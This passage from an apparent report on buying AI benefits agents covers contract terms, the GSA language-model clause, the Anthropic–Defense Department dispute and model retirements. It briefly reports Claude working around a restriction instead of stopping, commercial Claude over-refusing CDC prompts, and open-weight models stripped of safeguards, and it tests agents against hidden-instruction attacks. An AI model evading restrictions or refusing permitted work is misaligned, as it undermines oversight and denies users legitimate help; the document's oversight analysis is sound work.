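They are probably right about the performance audit. At that error rate, about 18 or 19 of every 20 randomly chosen fraud findings would have been wrong, so even a tiny sample would have revealed the problem. If the false accusations came at a steady pace over two years, there were about 1,400 a month, and an audit that stopped the system after three months would have spared roughly 30,000 people. An acceptance test on old cases with known outcomes might have spared nearly everyone who was falsely accused.

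A bias test might have missed the problem, because it compares how a system treats different groups, and this system could have been wrong 93% of the time for every group. Transparency terms would have helped only if someone at the agency had read the documents and understood what they implied.

No contract term could have made the agency act on what it learned. For much of the period, the agency let MiDAS issue fraud findings without a caseworker reviewing them. The vendor's contract could have required the software to support such a review, but the agency would still have had to staff it. The software could also have passed an audit against its specification if the specification itself treated innocent mismatches in the records as fraud. And the accused had a right to a fair hearing from the state, whatever the contract said.

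### Five terms for the county's agent

To avoid Michigan's position, the county can tie each piece of evidence to a duty, a trigger both sides can measure, and a remedy that applies without new negotiation. A small county may not get the vendor to accept every term, but these five cover the failures most likely to hurt applicants.

| Evidence | Vendor's duty | Measurable trigger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
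| The vendor's test report | Warrant that the report is accurate and covers the version delivered | The report is missing at delivery, or describes another version | The county withholds acceptance and payment; it may cancel after 30 days |
| Quarterly sample of 1,000 complete applications | Keep sound claims out of the missing-documents queue | More than 20 of the 1,000 go there | Vendor repairs the agent and pays for a retest; after a second miss, the county may leave with a refund for the unused months |
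| Results of hidden-instruction attacks | Fix every attack that works, then retest | One attack changes a queue | The county suspends the agent and its fees until the retest succeeds |
| Logs of the agent's choices | Record every choice and supply the record within one working day | Any record is missing from a monthly check of 100 files | Vendor pays staff to re-sort every application without a record |
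| Stop drill, run twice a year | Let the supervisor halt the agent within one minute, with no letters sent afterwards | The halt takes longer, or a letter goes out | Staff route applications by hand at the vendor's expense until a new drill succeeds |

The trigger in the second row, a limit of 20 errors, is deliberately looser than the pass mark of 12 that the county set for its acceptance test. If the county applied the stricter mark every quarter, an agent with a true error rate of 1% would have about a 60% chance of failing at least once a year by chance, and the vendor would be right to refuse the term. Under the looser limit, the same agent would almost never trigger the remedy. An agent whose error rate had risen to 3% would have about a 97% chance of triggering it in any one quarter, and one at exactly 2% would have about a 90% chance of triggering it within a year. Caseworkers have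 to label a new sample each time, so the county should also settle in the contract who pays for the rounds that the agent passes.

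## A worked case: the US federal clause for language models

The European and Australian clauses are optional, but the US government now has one that its purchasing officials must use. Since 19 October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, has had to include clause GSAR 552.239-7001 in new contracts for products built around a large language model (LLM). GSA published two drafts before the final text, so readers can trace how an AI policy became duties for vendors and which duties were dropped.

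### The memoranda behind the clause

In April 2025, OMB issued memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, which sets out what federal agencies must secure in their AI contracts. A vendor may not use an agency's non-public data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. The agency must be able to take its data elsewhere and monitor the system's performance, and the vendor must notify it before adding new AI features. For high-impact uses, the vendor must support the testing and oversight that M-25-21 requires of the agency. M-25-22 also directs agencies to favour AI developed and produced in the United States.

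M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, followed in December 2025 and covers only LLMs. It carries out President Trump's order that agencies buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. An agency must obtain at least four things from the vendor: its acceptable use policy, a model or system card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. The agency can also ask for more, such as the results of bias evaluations. Under this memorandum, the agency collects the system card to judge bias, although the card may well report safety tests too.

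Both memoranda are instructions to agencies, so a vendor has to comply only when an agency writes their requirements into a contract. GSA negotiates contracts that the whole government uses, so its wording has more influence than any single department's. The law firm Bradley (2026) interprets M-25-22 as directing every agency to adopt requirements similar to GSA's, and expects a government-wide rule to follow.

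### From the March draft to the final text

GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), industry objected at once to its broad scope, its ban on foreign components, the government's unlimited licence, and GSA's informal process. GSA postponed the clause and published a heavily revised draft on 17 June. It received more than 75 comments over the summer and announced the final text on 28 September.

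| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any AI that a contractor supplies or uses under a GSA contract | LLMs that process government data, except in common commercial products or where incidental | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Who is bound | The contractor, which answers for every AI provider behind it | The contractor and four types of LLM company, each with its own flow-down terms | The contractor and subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
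| Disclosure | All AI systems used, within 30 days after award; documents on request | Changes made to satisfy foreign rules, within 30 days after award; documents on request, except trade secrets | Documents and testing methods on request; proof of vetting |
| Testing | Government may run its own tests at any time; contractor must supply the tools | Same, but government must reveal its tests if it acts against a vendor over bias | Government may run its own tests; contractor makes best efforts to supply the tools |
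| Change notice | Seven days after identifying a harmful change; 30 days before some planned changes | Much the same, with more leeway in emergencies | Seven days after identifying a harmful change |
| Open models | No foreign AI components, even open-source ones | Incidental foreign components allowed if they bring no foreign control | Foreign-control terms need not flow down to fully open models or open-source components |
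| Liability for decommissioning | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Cap set by the contracting officer | Cap of 25% of the affected order |

GSA said it did not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison, so readers have to infer the reason for most changes from the earlier comments. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the final text includes changes some industry groups had requested.

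The scope shrank because the March draft reached contractors that were not selling AI. It could have applied to a firm that repaired government buildings and used an AI tool to schedule its electricians. The June draft was narrower, but Jenner & Block warned that it might still cover a consultant who put government data into an outside chatbot to prepare a report. The final text excludes such internal use unless the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, decides otherwise.

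BSA, a software industry group, wanted a wider exception for commercial products. GSA instead expressly covered AI-enabled document and productivity tools in the final clause, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. This is sensible because an official can paste a confidential file into an AI writing assistant as easily as into a chatbot.

The four types of company disappeared from the clause after Nvidia and others objected to duties based on who had built a model. Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's external affairs chief, wrote, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." A company that publishes a model for anyone to download may never learn that a federal contractor is using it, so it could hardly accept federal contract terms. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, likewise called the flow-down duties for developers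 of open-weight models unworkable.

The limits on foreign control also raised concerns about open models. BSA asked GSA to drop those limits for open-source components. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, an August report by Will (2026), found that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had major concerns about the possible exclusion of open-source AI. GSA partly accommodated these concerns. Under the final text, contractors need not pass the foreign-control terms down for open-source components or for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the architecture, parameters, code and datasets. The exception does not cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters but not the training code and data. Many of the models that companies advertise as open are open-weight.

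The wording on unbiased AI changed twice. In March, the contractor had to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that its system followed the principles. The June wording removed that qualifier and required the contractor to ensure that the system followed them. An LLM that answers 10,000 questions will get some of them wrong, so a strict reading of the June wording would have put every vendor in breach. Companies and civil liberties groups both objected. The final text no longer lists the principles, and requires "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity when users ask for facts, and indicate uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

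GSA also removed a March term that let the government use a system for "any lawful Government purpose", regardless of the vendor's policies. That demand has caused a separate dispute between the government and developers.

### When the clause applies and whom it binds

Suppose a federal agency buys the same benefits agent that the county is considering. The clause applies because the LLM is a material part of the product and the agency will give it government data. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) lists chatbots, generative assistants and agentic systems among the covered products.

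In some contracts the clause is "self-deleting", meaning it is printed there but has no effect. This happens when the contractor uses an LLM only in its own internal systems, or when the product has an LLM feature that the government does not require, does not open and does not use on its data. For example, if an agency buys payroll software and never opens the built-in assistant, the clause does not protect the agency, but the agency does not need that protection until someone switches the assistant on.

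The vendor must pass the clause down to any subcontractor that handles government data and designs, develops, deploys, operates or monitors the LLM. If the agent sends each application to the developer's servers, the developer handles government data, so the vendor must get it to agree to the clause. If the vendor instead downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, the developer never receives the applications. The final definition of a subcontractor would then seem to exclude the developer, and nobody would have promised the agency anything about how the model was trained.

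The vendor must also use "best efforts" to vet and monitor these subcontractors. This requires a serious attempt, but not a guarantee that every subcontractor will comply. The March draft had made the contractor responsible for its AI providers' compliance with the whole clause. The vendor shows compliance through its flow-down terms, vetting records, and attestations from subcontractors. The pension agency's experience with software attestations suggests that officials should read the attestations before filing them.

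When the agency's settings affect compliance, the vendor must also supply guidance, documentation and the technical means to configure the product properly. For example, if the benefits agent keeps a copy of every upload by default, the vendor has to explain how to turn that off.

### Testing and suspension

The government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. Zava explains that the government can test the product as the vendor has deployed and configured it for government users, so the tests can catch faults that testing the model alone would miss. The vendor must make best efforts to provide the tools and interfaces for these tests. An agency could write 1,000 applications with known correct queues, use a program to send them through the live benefits agent, and count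 the errors by the next morning.

The right is useful only to an agency that can write the test cases, pay for the computing and interpret the results, and the clause does not oblige any agency to run tests. The passages that Will quotes also do not define "safety", so one agency could test whether the agent obeys hidden instructions, while another could check only whether it refuses to write insults.

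Under the March draft, the government owned its benchmarks and did not have to show them to the vendor. Secret tests are useful largely because vendors cannot prepare for them, which is also why the county keeps its test files from its own vendor. Vendors dislike secret tests for the same reason, and their objection is stronger when a result leads to a penalty. The June draft therefore required the government to reveal its method when it cited biased AI as grounds for acting against a vendor.

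The government also "retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed its performance problems, so an agency can now suspend use before investigating. For the benefits agent, that could prevent a day or two of misrouted applications while the vendor and the agency argue about the cause. A buyer that copies this term should also state whether it keeps paying during the suspension.

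### What the contractor has to report

The vendor has 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause. For instance, if an engineer copied benefit applications into a dataset for training another product, the vendor would have to report it even if no outsider had seen the files. Both drafts had a separate 72-hour rule for security incidents, which also required a report to the cybersecurity agency CISA and daily updates until the vendor had resolved the problem.

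The vendor must give the seven-day notice when a material change to the model or service materially increases bias, weakens the safety guardrails or behavioural limits, or makes the outputs less accurate or truthful. According to Zava, the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and any harm it found. This is the clause's most direct requirement for safety evidence, but it applies only after a change has made the model or service worse.

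The seven days run from the day the vendor identifies the change. If an update makes the benefits agent worse and the vendor takes three weeks to discover this, its notice could arrive four weeks after the update and still be on time. At the county's volume, the agent would have sorted about 9,600 applications by then. A vendor that tests its updates poorly will identify fewer harmful changes and send fewer notices, so a year without notices is weak evidence that the product is stable.

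Before replacing a model, the vendor must use reasonable efforts to let the government try the new one alongside the old for at least 30 days if it is a major version, or 15 if it is a minor one. The duty is weaker when another company controls the model. In that case, the vendor must pass on that company's retirement notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement as soon as it becomes available.

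For agents, the vendor must also provide a summary of the steps the system recorded before answering: the actions it took, the model that handled the request, the sources it retrieved, and the people who had access as reviewers. The clause includes a caveat that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", but it can still be used to answer practical questions, such as whether the benefits agent opened the second page of an upload. A product that lacks this function when the contract is awarded can still comply if the vendor makes best efforts to develop it and offers an interim substitute.

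### Data, vendor terms and costs

Much of the clause protects the government's inputs to the model and the outputs it gets back. In both drafts, the government owned this data, and the vendor could not use it to train models or plan its marketing. Under the final text, companies that provide hosting, support or security may access the data only as far as the contract requires. When the contract ends, the vendor must permanently delete the data and anything it custom-built for the government, including fine-tuned model weights, and document the deletion.

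The final text also defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, had proposed a similar test at GSA's listening session in July. The definition includes records that are revealing only when combined. For example, a single log entry may show only that someone asked a question at 9 p.m., but thousands of entries could show that one office had suddenly begun working nights on claims from a particular region.

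Where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting commercial terms, including click-through licences. A vendor's standard ban on benchmarking therefore cannot stop the government from running its tests. But the clause binds only companies that have accepted it. If the model's developer has its own ban and has not agreed to the clause, the vendor could be bound by two conflicting contracts, so vendors have good reason to settle the flow-down terms with the developer before bidding.

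The last of the main terms caps what the vendor pays if the government ends the contract for cause and has to take the system out of service. If the agency placed a $400,000 order for the benefits agent and removing it cost $150,000, the vendor would owe at most $100,000, or 25% of the order. The cap covers only these decommissioning costs. The law firm Baker Botts notes that OMB has called compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment", which could expose a vendor to triple damages under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A vendor would be liable only if it submitted a false claim knowingly or recklessly, so an honest mistake about the model should not be enough.

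### What vendors do not have to show

The March draft does not require vendors to deliver a safety test result before award, and Wiley, Will and Zava do not describe such a requirement in the final text. They also do not mention a minimum score, an outside audit or a test for dangerous capabilities. An agency could sign a contract containing every term of the clause without seeing evidence that the product is safe.

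The March draft came closest to requiring testing in its list of documents that the government could request, which included system cards, performance metrics, known limitations, and whatever the agency needed for the impact assessment under M-25-21. However, the vendor had to supply only "existing commercial documentation", so a vendor that had never tested its agent against hidden instructions could have supplied nothing on the subject without breaching the contract. On bias, the draft asked for the vendor's testing methods, not the results. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause still requires vendors to provide, on request, documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles".

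By a rough word count, about half of the March draft's operative text covers who owns the government's data, where the vendor may keep it, what happens after a security incident, and how to export and delete the data. About a quarter covers how the model behaves, including the terms on testing, model changes and records of an agent's steps. The balance has probably shifted further towards data since then. GSA added the word "Data" to the title in June and cut most of the language on unbiased AI from the final text.

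This is a defensible choice for a clause that has to fit thousands of purchases. Every vendor can promise not to train on government data, but an accuracy figure that is useful for a benefits agent would be meaningless for a translation tool. Each agency therefore has to write tests for its own use into the solicitation. But a busy contracting officer may see an AI clause in the contract and assume the clause covers safety.

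### Objections from vendors and public-interest groups

Vendors' most practical complaint is that they cannot control the companies behind their products. BSA told GSA that firms supplying LLM services would probably be unable to comply unless they built custom systems for the government. The final text partly addresses this by making obligations follow the data and setting a best-efforts standard. But a small vendor whose model developer refuses the terms still has to find another model or give up the sale. This is harsh, but vendors should not send benefit applications to another company's servers if they cannot say what happens to them there.

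Others objected to the speed and cost. PSC had asked for a phased timetable, but GSA gave vendors three weeks between announcing the final clause and requiring it in new contracts. Palantir had called on GSA to withdraw the rule. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, acknowledged many improvements in October but said several areas could still keep technology companies out of the public sector. It is too early to know whether companies will leave, but few are likely to give up federal sales over a duty to delete data. The flow-down terms could favour large vendors with the lawyers to negotiate them.

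Public-interest groups worried more about political pressure on model outputs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had joined the Center for Democracy and Technology and two other organisations in opposing the unbiased AI requirements. After the final text came out, EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, said she wanted the government to test for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She feared that officials could label content ideological and then refuse to work with the vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology said even the duty to prioritise accuracy left some room for an official to "force the hand of a vendor".

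The critics are right about the vague phrase. A vendor cannot test for ideological content until somebody defines it, whereas it can check whether its agent sends complete applications to the wrong queue, because two caseworkers can agree on the answer. Until there is a definition, the vendor's easiest defence is to make the model avoid subjects that officials might dislike. GSA could reduce that risk by publishing examples of what would fail. A defender could still reply that the government may choose what it buys and can normally end a contract for its own convenience. Anex-Ries also thought the shorter version would do much less harm and called it a better balance.

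Tillipman welcomed the removal of most of the "unbiased AI" language with "Hallelujah", but noted that GSA was limited in how much it could remove while the president's order remained in force.

### Legal status and the Multiple Award Schedule

The clause is a class deviation, an approved departure from GSA's published regulation for a whole class of contracts. According to Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, GSA's contracting officers may use a deviation at once and must use it from its effective date, and it lasts until GSA rescinds it or makes it part of the regulation. Formal rulemaking, with another public comment period, is to follow and could change the wording again, but GSA has not set the dates. A contract signed in the meantime keeps the version it contains unless the parties amend it.

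Older contracts do not change automatically. A contracting officer may add the clause to one with appropriate consideration, meaning something of value to the vendor in return. GSA's main route into existing contracts is the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term agreements that let approved vendors sell to the whole government on terms settled in advance. GSA periodically updates all of these agreements at once in a "refresh". It first planned to add the AI clause in Refresh 31, moved it to Refresh 32, and then put it in Refresh 34, which it scheduled for 6 November 2026. Baker Botts wrote that, under the earlier draft, vendors would have 60 days to accept or lose access to the Schedule. If GSA kept to that date and the 60-day period, the deadline falls in early January 2027.

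The county could also get the clause by ordering its benefits agent through the Schedule. Federal law lets state and local governments order information technology from the Schedule, and the March draft defined "Government" broadly enough to include them. If the final text kept that definition, the county would get testing and suspension rights that it probably could not negotiate alone. Before ordering, it should ask the vendor for the signed modification to its Schedule contract and check that it includes clause 552.239-7001, because a vendor can be on the Schedule before it has accepted the clause.

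## Handling disagreement over safeguards

A buyer can ask its vendor for fewer safeguards, although the county has so far used what power it has to ask for more. A manager with a backlog might tell the vendor to let the agent send letters without a caseworker's approval, and a vendor that needs the sale has good reason to agree. The best-documented case of a buyer demanding fewer limits is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

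### From a contract term to a government-wide ban

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the usage policy for the department's work was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

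In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language in every department contract for AI services. ASIS International reports that he allowed 180 days for this.

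Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which lets the department shut a supplier out of sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

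The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic." GSA suspended Anthropic's models on the AI platform it runs for other agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. The Treasury followed the next Monday.

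The formal notice, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was narrower than Hegseth's post. Judge Lin described the notice's legal effect as excluding the company from purchases for national security systems. On the morning the notice arrived, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

Such a dispute can also harm a buyer who has no part in it. If the county's vendor had built the benefits agent on Claude and also sold scheduling software to the Army, then under Hegseth's post the vendor would have had to give up either its military work or its use of Claude for the county.

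### Who decides what a model may do

The government's case is about who is accountable for military decisions. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law, and courts can interpret it, but Anthropic is not elected. On this view, a supplier that forbids a lawful use is overruling those institutions by contract. Hegseth told the company that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. By that account, the department objected to a supplier setting limits, whether or not it wanted to cross them.

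The government also had a practical objection to vendors controlling lawful military uses. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, pointed to the uncertainty this creates when the system is mission-critical. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander facing incoming missiles cannot wait for such a call. Safeguards can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix this.

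Anthropic argued that a developer may refuse to sell its product for a use it judges unsafe. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the department makes military decisions and may choose another supplier. He argued that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved, and that using them this way would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

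Amodei argued that surveillance law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale." A contract that allows every lawful use would allow this surveillance. ASIS International makes a similar point about weapons, noting that the department could change its own policy to allow fully autonomous ones. Anthropic later added that its exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

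The government's argument is strongest against a supplier that approves uses one at a time during an operation, and weaker against a fixed limit that the buyer can read before signing and avoid by choosing another vendor. Anthropic's argument is strongest on reliability, because a developer knows how its model fails and can show the buyer the evidence. On surveillance, Anthropic relied on its view of what the law should forbid. Elected officials have the better claim to set that rule, but that does not oblige a company to sell.

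If the developer's terms require a caseworker to review every benefits decision, the county should ask whether that rule is based on test results or a policy choice. If it is based on test results, the county needs to see them before arguing that state law allows automated decisions.

### Two courts and two statutes

The department had used two statutes against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions that month and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had not given it a proper chance to respond before acting. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier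 than any other "black box" model and had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, two of the three judges upheld the department's exclusion of Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the department considered authorized (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Because Anthropic cannot alter a model it has already delivered, such a change would have to come in a new version. Judge Lin noted that the department and its cloud providers test each new version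 before using it. Tests can still miss a limit that appears only in rare situations.

The courts also disagreed about Anthropic's speech. The appeals court traced the label to the company's refusal of contract terms, as the title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) indicates. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, although Congress's own words describe different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling broadens what can count as a supply chain risk. The main problem for other vendors is uncertainty, because a vendor that insists on a usage limit now has to consider whether a federal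 buyer will treat that as a security threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He noted that the full court had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

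As of December 2026, the department may keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Judge Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the president's order and Hegseth's wider boycott, but agencies may still lawfully end their contracts with the company.

The lawsuits concern what the government may do to a vendor besides buying elsewhere. Anthropic writes in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it "has never challenged" a buyer's "fundamental prerogative" to reject a vendor over its terms, so a buyer that dislikes a vendor's safeguards can still go elsewhere. Neither court had to rule on that prerogative or decide whether Anthropic's two limits were wise.

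### The same demand in GSA's draft clause

The "any lawful Government purpose" term in GSA's March draft appeared a week after Trump's order. It would have extended the Defense Department's demand to the offices that process pensions, permits and benefits.

If a federal agency had bought the benefits agent under that draft, it could have removed the caseworkers wherever the law allowed, even if the model's developer required human review of benefits decisions. The vendor could not have relied on the developer's policy to object. It would also have had conflicting contracts, having promised the agency unrestricted use and promised the developer that use would be restricted.

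GSA dropped the term from the final text, so a developer's usage limits can remain in force where they do not conflict with the rest of the clause. Before signing, officials can read those limits in the acceptable use policy that agencies must obtain. But GSA's decision did not change Hegseth's January instruction for his own department, and another agency could still write a similar term into its contract.

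The county can list the permitted and prohibited uses in an annex, rather than accept an "any lawful use" term or one that lets the vendor restrict the agent whenever it likes. If the vendor or developer wants to add a restriction later, the vendor should give notice and let the county end the contract without penalty. If the county wants to remove a safeguard, the person who approved the agent should sign the request, give reasons and have the agent retested, so that a manager with a backlog can't get the safeguard removed just by calling the vendor.

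### What vendors concede in practice

The court record shows in unusual detail how a developer negotiates. Anthropic, which had an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million, exchanged drafts for three months and gave way on most of its usage restrictions but refused to move on two points. Hegseth said many other vendors had never raised such concerns, though he was a party to the dispute and was pressing for a deal. If he was right, a large enough buyer can get most developers to give up usage limits without much argument.

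Evidence about ordinary buyers is much thinner. Kim and Kesari counted the terms in signed state contracts, but those contracts do not show whether vendors refused stronger terms or states never asked for them. An IT director told Johnson and colleagues about rejecting a secretive vendor, but one case is not enough to estimate how often such a refusal works. Neither study compares what buyers requested with what vendors accepted.

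The county can help fill the gap by recording each term it requests, the vendor's reply and the final wording. If members of the GovAI Coalition shared these records, the next county could check a vendor's claim that it never agrees to a particular term.

### When the terms are not negotiable

Suppose the county would pay a vendor $60,000 a year, which is 1% of the vendor's $6 million annual revenue. Rewriting its standard contract for one customer might cost the vendor more in lawyers' time than the sale is worth. The vendor may have as little influence over the model's developer, whose click-through terms it accepted, as the county has over the vendor.

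A vendor that refuses to edit its standard terms may still sign a short order form that takes precedence over them. The county should use the order form for the few promises it needs most, such as the accuracy of the test report and the right to end the contract. It should also ask for the developer's terms that the vendor is passing on. The vendor can fairly refuse a warranty about the model's training data because the developer won't allow it, but that is a poor reason to withhold the results of tests the vendor ran on its own agent.

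### Open-weight models

With an open-weight model, there may be nobody to negotiate with. The county's IT department could download one and connect it to the case files, and the only agreement would be a licence that disclaims all responsibility. OMB exempted agencies from the attestation forms for free software, but this did not make the software safer.

Usage limits on these models are also harder to enforce. A licence may prohibit surveillance, but the developer cannot see what happens on the buyer's machines, and anyone with the parameters can retrain the model to refuse fewer requests. A buyer who wanted no technical restrictions could choose such a model and avoid the argument that Anthropic and the department had. A careless buyer could also install a copy whose safeguards a stranger has already removed.

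In exchange, the county gets several things that a vendor's hosted model does not provide by default. It can keep exactly the version it tested, run as many tests as it likes, and keep applicants' files on its own servers. The developer also cannot withdraw or change a copy that the county already holds.

Due diligence then becomes the county's own work:

- Download the files from the developer's official page, and compare their checksums (short codes that change if a file changes) with the published ones.
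- Read the licence and the model card, and look for tests by outsiders. CAISI's report on DeepSeek, for instance, would have warned the county about hidden instructions.
- Test the model inside the finished agent, including its resistance to attack. Even a long test may miss a hidden trigger, because the testers would have to guess it.
- Name an employee who will watch for newly discovered flaws and can take the agent offline, because no vendor will call.

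If a vendor built its agent on an open-weight model, the county can still question the vendor, which chose the model and may have retrained it. The vendor should be able to identify the exact version, describe its changes and produce its own tests, not just say that the model is open source.

### Substitutes for bargaining power

A county that cannot get the terms changed can still have someone else ask, use the agent differently, or decide not to buy it.

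| Option | What the county gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Joint purchasing | Ten similar counties would be worth 10% of the vendor's revenue instead of 1% | Months of coordination, and terms that every member can accept |
| Buying through a larger contract | Testing and suspension rights it could not win alone | Little chance to change the terms, including bad ones |
| Narrower use | Fewer ways for the agent to harm applicants | Staff time for the work the agent no longer does |
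| Own testing | Evidence the vendor would not supply | About 167 hours to label 1,000 files, or $8,300 at $50 an hour, and more after each major change |
| Walking away | No exposure to a product it cannot check | The expected savings, and the time already spent on the purchase |

Narrower use is the easiest option to underrate because it needs nobody's agreement. Suppose the agent would send 3,000 of the 10,000 monthly applications to the missing-documents queue, and the vendor will not warrant the accuracy of those decisions. The county could have the agent pass those files to staff instead. At four minutes each, sorting them would take 200 hours a month, costing $10,000. If sorting the other 7,000 by hand would also take four minutes each, the agent would still save about 467 hours a month before review time. The county would give up 30% of the gross saving to keep the agent from making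 the decision most likely to delay a sound claim. Staff would still have to check the files that the agent sends elsewhere.

Joint purchasing and testing work well together because counties that share a test report can make specific demands of the vendor. But testing alone gives a county no remedy if the agent fails after the contract is signed. Without an exit clause, the county would still have to pay for a product it knows is failing.

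Being able to walk away gives the county leverage only if it can work without the agent. The Defense Department gave itself six months to remove Claude even though it had other AI suppliers. If the county reassigns its intake staff before the negotiation ends, it will find it hard to refuse the vendor's terms, so it should keep those staff in place until it signs a contract it can accept.

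## Keeping the evidence current after signature

If the county signs a contract and the agent passes its tests, the approval covers one version of the agent doing one job. Both the version and the job can change within a year.

The model may be the first thing to change after signature. OpenAI is due to shut down its August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. Anthropic retired its August 2025 model, Claude Opus 4.1, after 12 months. At that pace, a vendor would use five to seven models over a seven-year contract, the average length in Kim and Kesari's national dataset. If the vendor has fine-tuned a model, meaning trained it further on benefit applications, it loses that version when the original is retired. From 6 January 2027, OpenAI's customers cannot fine-tune a replacement through its self-service platform.

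Developers also change how their models behave, and even a safety improvement can call for a new test. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was changing its training because Claude sometimes worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A model that stops more readily might also stop at every blurred payslip and leave staff to handle the files.

The county can also make its own evidence out of date, for example by adding a housing grant to the application form or accepting photographs from phones. If it cuts its reviewers from three to two, each application gets 1.2 minutes of checking instead of 1.8, and the earlier test of the reviewers no longer reflects the conditions they work under.

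### How much warning developers give

The minimum notice depends on the developer and the type of model, as OpenAI's retirement schedule and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* show.

| Type of model | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026 |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | 3 months | GPT Image 2: 10 November 2026 to 10 February 2027 |
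| OpenAI, previews | Can be as little as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 Cyber preview: 5 November 2026 to 1 February 2027 |
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027 |

A vendor cannot count on the full six months' notice from OpenAI. The company reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026, it gave three months' notice for versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which appear to be generally available models, without stating a reason in its schedule for the shorter period.

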